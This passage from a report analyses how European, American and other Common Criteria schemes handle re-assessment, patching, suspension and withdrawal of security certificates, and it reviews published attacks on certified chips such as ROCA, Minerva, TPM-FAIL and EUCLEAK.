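The regulation does not define "scope". A lower AVA_VAN level or a certificate that leaves out the failed function would presumably qualify. The chip with the 22-point attack would then lose its level 5 certificate and might receive one for level 4. The holder can't keep the result private, because the European Commission requires the re-assessment report to go to the national cybersecurity authority and to ENISA for publication.

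The EUCC rule is clearer for buyers, because a certificate at level 5 cannot remain in force after a re-assessment finds that the product reaches only level 4. But it also gives a holder who expects to fail a stronger reason not to request a re-assessment, since the holder would lose the certificate and perhaps the customers who require it. Under the CCRA rules, publishing a bad result can at worst embarrass the holder.

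### Who can start a review

The CCRA rules describe re-assessment as something the certificate holder may want. They do not mention requests from customers or from researchers who have broken the product. The CCDB does not defend this choice, but there are practical reasons for it. The laboratory needs the developer's cooperation to see confidential design documents, and somebody has to pay for the work. If anyone could force a re-assessment, a competitor might use the procedure to cause trouble.

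The disadvantage is that the company with the most to lose decides whether to have its product re-assessed. Holders confident of passing have a good reason to request re-assessment, since passing extends the certificate's validity, while those who are worried can wait for the certificate to expire. Published re-assessments are therefore likely to give too favourable a picture of certified products in general.

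Under the EUCC, a holder may ask for a review when its certificate has no more than nine months left, when something has changed that could affect the product's security, or when it wants confirmation that the product resists current attacks. The certification body can also open a review without a request, "for other justified reasons". The European Commission does not list these reasons, but convincing evidence of a new attack would surely be one. Once somebody reports a vulnerability, the holder also has duties that limit its freedom to do nothing.

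National cybersecurity authorities provide a further check. Each year they must sample at least 4% of EUCC certificates, chosen by risk assessment, and they can ask the certification body to re-assess a sampled product. An authority responsible for 100 certificates could meet the minimum by sampling four a year. Over five years it would sample at most 20, so at least 80 could expire without this check. Sampling by risk should make the authority more likely to find a weak product, but only if it knows which products new attacks threaten.

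### Why the same laboratory

Both regimes send the product back to the laboratory that first tested it. That laboratory has the old results, knows which attacks came close to succeeding and has already studied the design. A different laboratory would have to learn all this from the file, and the developer would have to entrust its source code to another company. Using the same laboratory also makes it more likely that a difference between the two ratings comes from new attacks rather than from two teams judging differently.

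A weakness of this arrangement is that evaluators who missed a whole family of attacks because nobody on their team knew the technique may miss it again. They may also be reluctant to report that the weakness was always there and they should have found it, and may prefer to attribute the failure to attackers' progress. The certification body reviews their work, but it relies mostly on their written report, which may not show that an attack was never tried.

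The EUCC allows a change of laboratory only when a laboratory has failed to meet its obligations. The national authority can then have products tested by that laboratory or by another one that is better placed to find out which certificates the failure affects. The rules on ordinary re-assessment contain no such choice. A sensible compromise, not part of either regime, would be to let a second laboratory search for new attacks while the original one rates them. This would bring in fresh knowledge without repeating the whole evaluation, although the developer would still have to share some of its secrets with the second laboratory.

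### The difficulty with patches

Re-assessment helps to establish that a product has become vulnerable, but it does not repair the product, and the certificate does not cover a repaired version.

The CCDB says that a bug fix may be minor or major, since nobody can predict how far its effects will reach. The European Commission is more definite about security flaws. The preamble to the December 2025 amendment lists fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, which should require re-evaluation.

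This is consistent with the definition of a major change as one that may harm assurance, if the emphasis falls on "may". A repair is supposed to improve assurance, but before anyone has tested it, it might fail to stop the attack or might open the way to another. In *Comments on Draft EUCC Implementing Act* (August 2025), the industry association Eurosmart asked for the definition to cover important changes with either a positive or a negative effect, but the Commission kept the word "adversely".

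For the encrypted drive, the maker could write new software that disguises the power consumption. This repair would change the cryptographic code, and the Joint Interpretation Library recommends new side-channel and fault-injection tests for such changes. It would be unwise to rely on the maker's assurance that the repair works, since the maker also believed that the first version worked.

While the laboratory tests the new software, only the old version is certified. Under the EUCC's rule on identical products, the maker may not call the repaired drive certified, even though a proficient thief can open the certified one within a week. A public office whose purchasing rules require a certificate would have to buy the less secure drive. If the certification body suspends or withdraws the old certificate, buyers are no longer misled, but the office has no certified drive to buy.

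### The certified patch procedure

Under the EUCC, an applicant may include a patch management procedure in the original certification, so that the patching method is examined in advance. The applicant must describe how it develops and releases patches, how the product installs them, and how evaluators can confirm that the installation mechanism is effective.

The laboratory then checks that the developer has built the mechanism as described and that it performs as claimed. It also checks that the parts of the product are separated well enough that a patch outside the target of evaluation does not affect the target's security. The certification body includes the outcome in the certification report, where a buyer can look for it.

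After certification the holder may apply patches made under the procedure. What it has to do within five working days depends on the patch.

| What the patch concerns | What the holder does within five working days | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Functions outside the target of evaluation | Reports the patch to the certification body | It stays as it is |
| A minor change determined in advance | Submits the patch to the laboratory for review | The certification body takes the appropriate action on a new version of the certificate and updates the certification report |
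| A confirmed vulnerability with critical effects on the product's security | Submits the patch to the laboratory for re-evaluation, and may deploy it in the meantime | The certification body begins the related certification work after hearing from the laboratory |

Under the provision for critical vulnerabilities, if the maker of the drive had included a patch procedure and the leaking key counted as critical, the maker could send customers the new software without waiting for the laboratory to finish testing it. Customers would risk a faulty repair, but they would no longer be using a drive with a known and easy attack.

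The European Commission's rules set the five-day deadline for the holder but set none for the laboratory. They do not state when the five days begin, although the natural reading is that they run from the day the holder applies the patch. They also leave unclear whether the patched drive counts as certified during the re-evaluation. The obligation to sell only identical products suggests that it does not, but the certification includes the procedure itself, so a holder could argue that patches made under it are covered. The public office would need an answer before it installed the patch. The amendment of December 2025 left this part of the regulation unchanged.

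Less serious flaws may take longer to repair than critical ones. If a patch makes a major change to fix a newly discovered vulnerability without critical effects, the ordinary review applies, and the certificate holder lacks the express permission to deploy first that it would have for a critical flaw. This is defensible because an untested patch is itself a risk, which only a severe flaw justifies taking. But the distinction depends on the word "critical", which the regulation does not define. A holder therefore has reason to call a flaw critical if it wants to deploy quickly, or to avoid the term if it is worried about its reputation.

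The procedure is also voluntary, and it helps little when the flaw is in the circuit itself. A chip maker can sometimes correct a circuit with a metal fix, a small change to the chip's wiring. The Joint Interpretation Library treats such a fix as major if it affects the voltage regulation, since it may change what someone can learn by measuring the chip. Even if the laboratory approves the new chip quickly, cards already issued still contain the old one.

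## Suspension and withdrawal under the European scheme

In Articles 33 to 39 of the EUCC, the European Commission requires certificate holders to take a series of steps when they find or hear of a possible vulnerability in their product, rather than wait for the certificate to expire. Depending on the vulnerability, they may keep the certificate, have to repair the product, or lose the certificate.

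### From a report to a score

Every certificate holder must publish a way for users, certification bodies and security researchers to report vulnerabilities. Suppose the encrypted drive is certified at AVA_VAN.3 and a researcher sends its maker a program that extracts the key. The maker must record the report and analyse the vulnerability's impact even if it doubts the claim, because the duty also covers potential vulnerabilities. If the weakness were in a certified chip, the chip maker would also have to inform the holders of certificates for products built on it.

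The analysis compares the weakness with the claims in the certificate. A flaw in a part of the drive that the laboratory did not evaluate may have no effect on the certificate, even if it seriously harms customers. Where applicable, the holder calculates the attack potential on the evaluators' points scale and takes the certified AVA_VAN level into account. With the published program, the attack on the drive scores 9 points, which is too low for level 3.

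The holder must finish the analysis in a time appropriate to how exploitable and critical the vulnerability is, but there is no fixed number of days. This makes some sense, since an attack that anyone can run with a downloaded program is more urgent than one that takes months in a laboratory, but it also lets a slow holder argue that the time it took was appropriate.

If the analysis shows that the vulnerability probably affects the product's conformity with its certificate, the holder writes a vulnerability impact analysis report and sends it to the certification body or the national cybersecurity authority "without undue delay". The report covers the effect on the product, how close or available an attack is, whether a remedy exists and what it might be. Any details of how to carry out the attack stay confidential. If the holder finds no likely effect, it doesn't have to write a report,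 and the certification body sees the analysis only if it asks, though the holder must answer reasonable requests.

### Three possible conclusions

| What the holder's report concludes | What the holder does | What happens to the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The vulnerability is residual | Monitors it | It stays as it is |
| The vulnerability is not residual, and a remedy exists | Proposes a remedy | The certification body reviews it and may suspend it in the meantime |
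| The vulnerability is not residual, and no remedy exists | Stops advertising the product as certified | The certification body must withdraw it |

Before anyone published the attack program, the weakness in the drive was residual. The European Commission requires certificate holders to monitor residual weaknesses in case changes in the product's surroundings make them exploitable. A new attack program is not obviously such a change, but holders also have a general duty to follow vulnerability information about their products, so the publication should still prompt the drive's maker to repeat the analysis.

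When a weakness can be fixed, the maker proposes a repair and the certification body reviews the certificate. The scope of the review depends on the proposed repair. Article 36 sets no deadline for the proposal.

If there is no remedy, the certification body must withdraw the certificate, even if many people depend on the product or few attackers know the method. But the regulation does not define when a vulnerability "can be remedied", so it is unclear how the rule applies when a chip maker can correct only future chips. The better reading is probably that the old chip has no remedy and the corrected one needs its own certificate, though a maker could argue that its correction is the remedy.

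Another problem arises when a 22-point attack breaks a chip certified at level 5. The provision on vulnerabilities without a remedy mentions only withdrawal, and the European Commission left it unchanged when it clarified the outcomes of re-assessment in December 2025. The provision does not prevent the maker from applying for a new certificate at level 4. But a maker that expects this result has a reason to request a re-assessment first, because that procedure expressly allows a replacement certificate.

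The certification body that issued a certificate is normally the one that withdraws it, and the holder may request withdrawal. The regulation does not affect the national authority's separate power to withdraw certificates under the EU's Cybersecurity Act.

### What suspension does

While the holder works on a remedy, the certification body may suspend the certificate for up to 42 days, depending on the circumstances. The period starts the day after the decision, so a suspension decided on 2 March 2026 could last from 3 March to 13 April. The national authority can authorise an extension in justified cases, but the total suspension may not exceed one year.

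A suspended certificate remains valid, although the holder may not advertise it. ENISA publishes the status of every EUCC certificate and distinguishes suspended certificates from those in force. A public office whose purchasing rules require only a valid certificate could keep buying an encrypted drive while its certificate is suspended. To prevent this, the office would have to require a certificate that ENISA lists as in force.

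Because a suspended certificate remains valid, a certification body can act quickly on uncertain evidence, and the holder doesn't have to apply for a new certificate if the evidence turns out to be wrong. But the certification body doesn't have to suspend the certificate during the review, and if it doesn't, the holder has no suspension to announce to its customers.

The European Commission does not specify what happens if a year passes without a remedy. The certification body would presumably have to withdraw the certificate, since its review must end in a decision and it could hardly confirm a certificate for a product it knows to be vulnerable at the certified level.

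### The 30-day path for other faults

A product can also break the scheme's rules without having a vulnerability, for instance if the maker lets the security controls at its factory lapse. Or the holder may break a commitment, for example by advertising functions that the certificate doesn't cover. In both cases, the certification body determines that a breach has occurred and sets a time limit.

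| | Vulnerability | Other non-conformity of the product | Breach of the holder's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the first finding | Usually the holder | The certification body | The certification body |
| Time limit | An "appropriate" time for the analysis; none stated for proposing a remedy | At most 30 days to propose a remedy | At most 30 days to take remedial action |
| When the certification body may suspend | During its review, pending a remedy | At once in an emergency or if the holder does not cooperate | If the holder proposes no appropriate remedy in time |
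| When the holder may lose the certificate | After the review; always if no remedy exists | If it proposes no appropriate remedy in time, or after the review | If it proposes no appropriate remedy in time; always if breaches continue or recur |

The article on non-conforming products expressly excludes vulnerabilities. A maker with lax factory controls therefore has at most 30 days to propose a remedy, while the maker of the encrypted drive has no fixed deadline. One possible reason is that repairs to a factory procedure are much easier to plan than repairs to a cryptographic program.

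The rule in the third column closes part of the gap, because it makes neglecting the duties on vulnerabilities a breach in itself. If the drive's maker ignores the researcher, the certification body must give the maker no more than 30 days to correct this. If the maker then proposes nothing suitable, the certification body must suspend or withdraw the certificate. A maker that answers slowly is harder to deal with, since it can claim to be working within an appropriate time.

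### What authorities and buyers learn

Some EU laws let a manufacturer use a certificate to show that its product meets a legal requirement, as the AI Act does for cybersecurity. The market surveillance authorities that enforce these laws then presume that the product complies. When a certification body suspends an EUCC certificate that supports such a presumption, the national cybersecurity authority must inform the relevant market surveillance authority.

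The European Commission has not said that the presumption ends when a certificate is suspended. Since the certificate stays valid, the presumption probably continues unless the other law provides otherwise, and the market surveillance authority has to decide whether to investigate. The effect of withdrawal is clearer, because the manufacturer no longer has a certificate to rely on. The national authority must notify market surveillance authorities of withdrawals as well as suspensions.

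Market surveillance authorities may learn of a vulnerability late. If another kind of fault in a product might affect compliance with another law, the certification body must alert the national authority without delay, and the national authority must immediately inform the market surveillance authority. The article containing this rule excludes vulnerabilities, so the regulation has no equivalent duty to warn the market surveillance authority when a certificate remains in force while its holder prepares a repair.

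When a certification body reports a vulnerability to its national cybersecurity authority, it must explain the vulnerability's impact, the changes the product needs and, where known, the implications for other certified products. The report leaves out the method of attack. The national authority shares this information with ENISA and with its counterparts in other countries. Those authorities can ask their own certification bodies to check whether other certified products have the same weakness. This could be useful when the flaw is in a widely used software library, because one maker might otherwise fix its own product without anyone checking the others.

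The public learns nothing from the scheme while the holder is analysing a vulnerability. If the certification body suspends the certificate, the holder must notify purchasers and publish the suspension with the certification body's reasons. The holder may omit sensitive information and anything that would create a security risk. Certification bodies must inform ENISA of a change in status without delay, but the scheme sets no deadline in days for the holder's notice.

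A manufacturer may not know who owns a drive it sold through a shop. If the manufacturer used the EUCC mark, the owner can scan the accompanying QR code for a link to a website with information on the certificate's validity, but only owners who think to check will benefit.

Buyers may learn less after a withdrawal than after a suspension. The article on withdrawal requires notices to authorities and ENISA, but it does not repeat the holder's duty to notify purchasers. The holder must enter "any publicly known and remediated vulnerability" in the European vulnerability database or another online repository. Read literally, this excludes flaws that cannot be repaired, the only case in which withdrawal is compulsory. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for attacking devices still in use, but a maker can warn owners that a drive no longer protects their files without explaining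 how to open it.

### Withdrawal in Singapore, Germany and the United States

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore publishes separate lists of certified, archived and revoked products. Its *Singapore Common Criteria Scheme Revoked Product List* is empty, and its overview page, *Singapore Common Criteria Scheme*, still showed no revoked products in March 2026.

This does not show that every product certified in Singapore has withstood later attacks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Common Criteria Scheme Archived Certified Product List* has seven entries. One is a data diode, which lets data through in only one direction. Its certificate ran from 23 March 2020 to 23 March 2025. Under the CCRA rules, a product that fails a re-assessment also goes to the archive if the certificate holder keeps the result private. An outsider would struggle to tell such a failure from an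 ordinary expiry, although a product archived before its expiry date would deserve a closer look. ENISA avoids this confusion by using separate statuses for withdrawn and expired certificates.

In Germany, BSI's *Product certification IT security certification scheme Common Criteria CC* sets out the certification procedure and refines a general programme document for certified products, processes and services. German administrative law distinguishes between revoking a decision that was lawful when made and cancelling one that was unlawful from the start. Withdrawing a properly tested chip's certificate after a new attack would normally count as revocation, since nobody made a mistake in certifying the chip.

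The EUCC has largely replaced these national rules. The national schemes it covers ceased to have effect on 27 February 2025, and certification bodies had until 27 February 2026 to finish procedures already under way. These bodies may still review older national certificates, but any replacement must be an EUCC certificate.

The American scheme's withdrawal rule has been the subject of a documented dispute. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency manages, certifies products and places them on its Product Compliant List. Federal agencies must use this list when they buy commercial products for national security systems. Under NIAP's quality manual, its director will withdraw a certificate if evidence "conclusively demonstrates" that the product no longer meets its evaluation criteria.

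*The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), an advisory from the US Defense Department's Office of Inspector General, describes flaws in two products from the software company Ivanti. One product connects remote users to a network over the internet, and the other controls which users and devices may join a network. Ivanti disclosed two serious flaws affecting both products on 10 January 2024, and three more by 8 February. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects US civilian government networks, reported that attackers were getting around Ivanti's earlier countermeasures, including its patches.

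NIAP nevertheless certified both products on 23 February. Its officials relied on the laboratory's report that Ivanti had patched the flaws, and they told the auditors they did not know about the fifth flaw or the replacement patches. The auditors alerted NIAP on 14 May 2024, but both products were still on the list on 30 July 2025.

National Security Agency officials said NIAP had no policy allowing it to remove a certified product. The DoD Office of Inspector General cited the withdrawal rule in NIAP's own manual and considered the incomplete vulnerability testing part of an adequate reason to use it. NIAP then removed the versions it had certified in February 2024 but left newer versions, certified in June 2025, on the list. The auditors asked about those too.

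The revised American policies are more specific. Since May 2025, NIAP can remove a product without notice if the vendor fails to report a vulnerability or if national guidance requires removal. A July 2025 revision also allows it to withdraw a product's certificate if a law or government directive prohibits the product's use. NIAP also agreed to cite the directive when it announces a removal. These rules should help in a case like Ivanti's, where the National Security Agency had already issued an emergency directive. They help less when a researcher breaks a product that no authority has banned, because NIAP would have to use the older rule, which requires conclusive evidence.

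The American rules also classify flaws differently. According to *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*, an article by the testing laboratory atsec, a flaw now prevents a product from joining the list mainly if it meets three conditions. The evaluated part of the product must use the affected component, an attacker must be able to exploit the flaw remotely, and the result must be serious, such as a leaked key or a bypassed login. NIAP may still require the vendor to address other flaws. The leak in the encrypted drive would not meet the second condition, because the thief has to attach probes, but it would count against the certificate under the EUCC's points system.

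NIAP also removes products whose makers no longer support them with regular updates, according to atsec. The EUCC has no such rule, so an unsupported product in Europe could stay certified until someone found an exploitable flaw. With no one to repair it, the flaw should then lead to withdrawal.

### The holder as first judge

One criticism of the European procedure is that the maker of a broken product writes the first analysis of whether it should keep its certificate. The maker decides whether the flaw affects the certificate, how many points the attack scores and whether a repair is possible. In the earlier example of an attacker with an AI assistant, the attack on the drive scored 13 points, assuming it took two weeks. If the maker estimated one day more, the time score would rise from 2 to 4 and the total to 15. The weakness would then be residual, and the maker would only have to monitor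 it.

Starting with the maker is practical because it has the design and source code and can often check a claim faster than anyone else. The European Commission also provides several ways to correct the maker if it is wrong. The certification body must monitor the products it has certified, using complaints, vulnerability information and what the certificate holder tells it. A researcher whose report the maker dismisses can therefore complain to the certification body, which can open a review on its own initiative.

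The national authority must monitor whether certificates still provide the assurance they express as threats change. Each year it samples at least 4% of certificates, taking account of product type, assurance level, holder, certification body and laboratory. It may also consider any other information it receives, so a researcher's complaint could bring a product into the sample. If the authority has sufficient reason to believe that a product no longer complies, it can investigate without waiting for the sample. It must inform its counterparts if the product was certified in another member state.

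Holders must also keep their certification records and a specimen of the product for at least five years after a certificate's withdrawal, and make them available on request. An authority could then have another laboratory repeat the attack on the specimen, which would be a much better check on the maker's score than rereading its report.

These safeguards should work fairly well for published attacks, since anyone can compare the publication with the maker's answer. They are weaker when the maker's own engineers find the flaw, or when a researcher reports it privately and accepts the maker's reply. If the maker then concludes that the certificate is unaffected, it sends no report, and the certification body may not know about the flaw.

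The regulation does not require holders to send the certification body a brief record of every potential vulnerability with its score. Adding this requirement would be a modest improvement, because the certification body could then question the scores closest to the limit. It would create a good deal of paperwork for products with many software components, though much less than a full report on each flaw.

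Independent information does not always lead to prompt withdrawal. In the Ivanti case, NIAP had the auditors' warning and a rule that allowed withdrawal, but left the products on its list for more than a year. A European certification body that disagrees with a holder's analysis can likewise open a review and withdraw the certificate, but the European Commission sets no deadline for doing so.

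## What happened when certified chips were broken

The best-known attacks on certified chips came before the EUCC and fell under the older national schemes. Researchers published four, ROCA, Minerva, TPM-FAIL and EUCLEAK, between 2017 and 2024. Each let an attacker recover secret keys from a product that had passed an evaluation or relied on a component that had.

In their accounts of these attacks, the researchers and manufacturers do not mention any certification body withdrawing a product's certificate. They were writing about the attacks and repairs, so they may have left out a withdrawal. They do report new firmware, new certificates and, in one case, a certificate that no longer covered the vulnerable code.

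Most of the certificates state an EAL, one of the standard's seven packages of assurance requirements. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the developer chose to meet additional requirements, such as a higher AVA_VAN level.

### ROCA

An RSA key pair starts from two large secret prime numbers. The owner publishes the product of these primes as part of the public key, and the private key is safe as long as nobody can work out the primes. Infineon, a large German chip maker, supplied a cryptographic library that chose primes with a particular structure, which left an attacker far fewer candidates to search. According to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, an attacker needed only the public key, not access to the card.

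CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would take at most 17 days and cost at most $40,300 in rented computing. A 1024-bit key would take at most 45 minutes and $76. The average key would take half the worst-case time and money. By early November 2017, a second team had used a summary of the first attack to build a better one.

The flaw had gone unnoticed for at least five years. *ROCA*, a web page by CRoCS, the Masaryk University research group in Brno that studied the flaw, traces it in devices certified at EAL5+ back to 2012 or earlier. One affected chip was Infineon's M7892, which BSI first certified in 2012 as BSI-DSZ-CC-0782.

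The security company RSA defended the chip maker in *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), arguing that the mathematical flaw was subtle and had only just been discovered. This is plausible, because the weakness was visible only in the public keys, and evaluators who measured the chip's power consumption to see whether it leaked its primes could have found nothing wrong. But the evaluation manual's exclusion of broken algorithms should not have applied, because the RSA algorithm was sound and the mistake was in how Infineon chose primes for it.

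Many of the affected chips were in identity cards, which also carry digital certificates, signed files that link a person's name to the public key on the card. States revoked or replaced these certificates because anyone who computed the private key could sign in that person's name. The product certificate is a separate document about the chip's design, so revoking digital certificates does not change it.

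BSI continued to certify the M7892 after the attack. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) lists five certificates for its B11 version between 2012 and 2020. He compiled the list for a different flaw, so it doesn't show which version of the RSA code each certificate covered or why any of them ended.

### Minerva

The other three attacks concern ECDSA, a method of signing messages. For every signature the chip picks a fresh random number *k*. The signature consists of a number *r*, which the chip calculates from *k*, and a number *s*:

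*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

Here *d* is the private key, *h* a digest of the message and *n* a fixed public number. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation and calculate the key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *n*

A few bits of *k* are also enough if the attacker has them for many signatures, because he can combine them using a mathematical technique called lattice reduction. So if a chip finishes sooner whenever *k* begins with zeros, he can recover the key just by timing it.

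On 18 March 2019 the Brno group found a vulnerable chip in a smart card called Athena IDProtect. CRoCS's *Minerva* reports that the group recovered the key from 2,100 signatures in about half an hour, using an ordinary card reader and a laptop. France's certification body, ANSSI, had certified the card in 2012 as ANSSI-CC-2012/23. Pwnie Awards' *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Best Cryptographic Attack* gives its certification level as EAL4+.

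Nobody had evaluated the ECDSA function that leaked. The card's certification documents placed ECDSA outside the security requirements. The code came from the chip maker Atmel's toolbox, which had its own French certificate from 2009 and offered a secure and a fast version of ECDSA. According to the toolbox's security target, the fast functions had no protection against power analysis and "must not be used for secure data". The card used the fast version anyway, as the chip company NXP, which had bought the card's maker Athena in 2015, confirmed to the researchers. The error stayed in the card for about seven years, although the warning had been public for ten years.

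NXP replied that it had moved the product line to its own hardware soon after the purchase and had later discontinued it. CRoCS believes owners of old cards probably cannot repair them, because the fault is in firmware they cannot access. The group mentions no action on either certificate. A certification body could well have decided there was nothing to review, since the card's certificate did not cover ECDSA and the toolbox's certificate included a warning against exactly this use.

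### TPM-FAIL

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores a computer's keys and signs with them, so that even someone who controls the operating system cannot copy them. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues measured how long several TPMs took to produce signatures, including an STMicroelectronics chip certified at EAL4+. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) identify the chip's certificate as ANSSI-CC-2018/41.

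With administrator rights on the computer, the researchers collected 40,000 signatures from this chip in about 80 minutes. One random number in 256 begins with eight zero bits, so they could expect about 156 signatures made with such numbers. They kept the 35 fastest and recovered the 256-bit key from them. If each signature reveals eight bits of information about the key, 35 reveal 280 bits. The researchers also attacked a server over a network by timing some 45,000 connections, but that server used Intel's firmware TPM instead of the certified chip.

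The evaluators of the STMicroelectronics chip had less of an excuse than those in the other cases, because the protection profile for TPMs expressly requires resistance to timing attacks. Researchers had also known for years how such attacks work and how to write code that always takes the same time. Moghimi and colleagues do not explain how the evaluation missed the leak. They describe the case as the second time, after ROCA, that a Common Criteria evaluation had failed to give the expected assurance, and they recommend an evaluation process that evolves continuously.

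The researchers informed STMicroelectronics on 15 May 2019, less than a year and a half after the certificate was issued, though the flaw may be older than the certificate. By 12 September they had tested an updated chip and found that it resisted the attack. According to STMicroelectronics' *Information on ECDSA signature generation*, the company also released firmware updates, which passed an evaluation, with support from the laboratory and the French certification body.

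For TPMs that never receive new firmware, STMicroelectronics' *ST33TPHF2ESPI, ST33TPHF20SPI, ST33TPHF2EI2C and ST33TPHF20I2C TPM 2.0 security recommendations* suggest replacing a key after a fixed number of signatures, so that an attacker can't collect enough of them. Neither document mentions withdrawing the old version's certificate. The new evaluation helped customers who installed the update, but it did not warn buyers who looked up the 2018 version.

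### EUCLEAK

In September 2024, Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, published a weakness in Infineon's signature code. He estimated that it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations, at AVA_VAN level 4 for TPMs and level 5 for the other chips. Certification bodies had also approved nearly 30 maintenance updates in that time.

To calculate *s*, a chip needs *k*⁻¹, the inverse of the random number. Infineon's library found it with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose duration depends on the numbers. The library first multiplied *k* by a second random number, a mask, so that an observer would learn only about the product. But the mask was only 32 bits long, so a computer can try all of the about four billion possible masks and see which one leads to the right key.

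Roche worked out the method on a programmable smart card with a similar chip, where he could choose the keys. He then applied it to a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites. The attacker has to open the device and hold an electromagnetic probe over the chip for a few minutes. The calculation afterwards took Roche about a day. His basic equipment cost about €10,000. The oscilloscope he used for the YubiKey added €30,000, but he believes the cheaper one would have been enough.

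Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on this form of the algorithm, and he quotes a 2020 paper that considered it safe, which helps explain why evaluators passed it. But there were signs of trouble. Infineon had masked the number, so somebody there must have seen that the inversion needed protection. Moghimi and colleagues had also observed in 2019 that an Infineon TPM took a varying time to sign, but they found no way to exploit this. It may or may not have been the same variation, but a laboratory with the source code could have checked much more easily than they could.

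According to Roche, a single laboratory, TÜViT, carried out all 80 evaluations, so the code had far fewer than 80 independent checks.

NinjaLab informed Infineon and the German and French authorities on 19 April 2024. On 3 July, two months before publication, a new certificate was issued for one version of the chip family, with all the cryptographic libraries removed from its scope. Roche does not say who asked for this or why, but the flaw is the obvious explanation, since the certificate would otherwise have covered code that Infineon knew to be weak. As a result, a company building a card on the chip could no longer rely on the chip's certificate for the card's signatures and would need its own library. Roche notes that the largest card makers usually have one.

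Infineon reported on 26 July that it had a working fix that used a longer mask. When Roche published, the repaired library had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation as far as he knew, and most chips already in use could not receive it. Yubico had switched to its own library in May, but only for newly made devices. Roche mentions no withdrawal of the older certificates.

He still advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, because they protect against fake login pages and the attack requires physical access. heise's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports an official severity score of 4.9 out of 10 (medium). Even a flaw of modest concern to most owners can contradict a certificate at the highest level.

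### Counting flaws in certified products

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure how often certified products turn out to be vulnerable, which four famous attacks do not show. They used their program, sec-certs, to analyse every certificate on the Common Criteria website. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, along with about 10,700 certification reports, security targets and maintenance reports.

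Their program links these certificates to the National Vulnerability Database, an American list of published flaws that identifies the products affected by each flaw in a standard format. For each certificate, the program looks for a product entry with the same manufacturer, a compatible version number and a similar name. It found matches for 684 certificates, or 13%. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of the matches correct.

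Of the active certificates, 88 (5%) had at least one published vulnerability, as did 274 (7%) of the archived ones. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification and 41% before it. The 41% may include vulnerabilities that were patched in the certified product and others in parts that the laboratory did not evaluate. The program treats every part of a product as if the certificate covered it.

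Products certified at higher AVA_VAN levels had somewhat less severe flaws, with a rank correlation of −0.34, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. The number of flaws was barely lower at higher levels (−0.08). The researchers call the first correlation strong, which seems overstated. It also doesn't prove that deeper testing prevents severe flaws, because simpler products may reach high levels more easily and may have milder flaws anyway.

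These results exclude smart cards. The program could link only two flaws in the database to certified smart cards: ROCA, with 16 certificates, and a flaw in NXP chips, with 7. The researchers explain that the smart-card industry does not report vulnerabilities mainly through the public database. The study therefore gives a fair picture of routers and operating systems but little evidence of how often certified chips fail.

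The researchers also read 25 maintenance reports for products in which a flaw had become public since certification. One report told users to keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, announced fixes for three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified. Several stated that a flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product but gave the reasons only in the confidential impact analysis, so customers cannot check whether they are correct. A lot can depend on where that boundary is drawn. For example, the security target of a certified network camera assumed that no attacker could connect to the local network, so evaluators probably never tested the camera's network interface.

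### How many certificates end early

The study has totals from 2023 for active and archived certificates, but none for withdrawn or suspended ones, because the public records do not show why a certificate ended. Singapore is an exception because it has a list of revoked products, but its scheme is small and the list is empty.

Janovsky and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of withdrawals after attacks and found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, which nobody is likely to have planned. Only 2 of the 43 products had a published vulnerability, so they suspect that manufacturers mostly give up certificates for other reasons. This method would miss certificates that a certification body withdrew in their second or third year, as well as flaws that never reached the vulnerability database. Still, if withdrawal after an attack had been common, one would expect more than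 two such cases.

The researchers ask certification schemes to publish the reason whenever a certificate ends, because the manufacturer may prefer not to disclose it. ENISA's separate statuses for EUCC certificates partly meet this request, but those certificates are too recent to appear in the study.

### Finding the other affected products

A certification body that learns of a flaw in one chip has to find out which other certificates depend on that chip. The documents for a card normally cite the certificate number of the chip inside. The sec-certs program recognises these numbers and draws a network of the references. Janovsky and colleagues tested it on the events around ROCA.

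In June 2017, four months before the flaw became public, Austria warned the other EU states about two products that used the card operating system CardOS. Its notice named the company that had assembled the platform but not Infineon. Estonia's government learned only in early September that its identity cards were vulnerable, shortly before local elections in which citizens could use the cards to vote online.

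The two CardOS certificates lead to two Infineon chips, and these lead to more than a hundred further certificates. Estonia's certificate, ANSSI-CC-2013/55, is not among them because its cards had a different Infineon chip with the same faulty library. The researchers could reach it only by starting again from every chip that contained version 1.02.013 of the library. The network was useful only after an expert had realised that the products shared the library.

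They repeated the exercise for three other attacks. "Titan" in the table below is a 2021 attack on the NXP chip in a Google login device.

| Attack | Certificates found without sec-certs | Certificates found with sec-certs |
|---|---|---|
| ROCA | 32, by searching for the library's version number | 16 linked directly to the flaw, and 119 that refer to those |
| TPM-FAIL | 1 | 6 with a vulnerable firmware version |
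| Minerva | 2 | 32 more that refer to the vulnerable toolbox versions |
| Titan | 11 | 7 linked directly to the flaw, and 15 more that refer to the vulnerable library |

The Titan search took a quarter of an hour, compared with half a day to a day for the original researchers. The larger counts include products that are only potentially vulnerable, because a card may cite a chip's certificate without using the faulty function, and some documents mention other certificates for unrelated reasons. The researchers also knew in advance what they were looking for. Even so, a list of 119 candidates gives a certification body a much better start than a single known case, especially if the chip maker is slow to name its customers.

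### Whether certification failed

Moghimi and colleagues, among others, read these cases as failures of certification, because attackers could extract keys from certified products. The opposing reading is that certification worked as intended, because a certificate covers only the evaluated functions, against attackers of a stated strength, and is based on what evaluators could reasonably know at the time.

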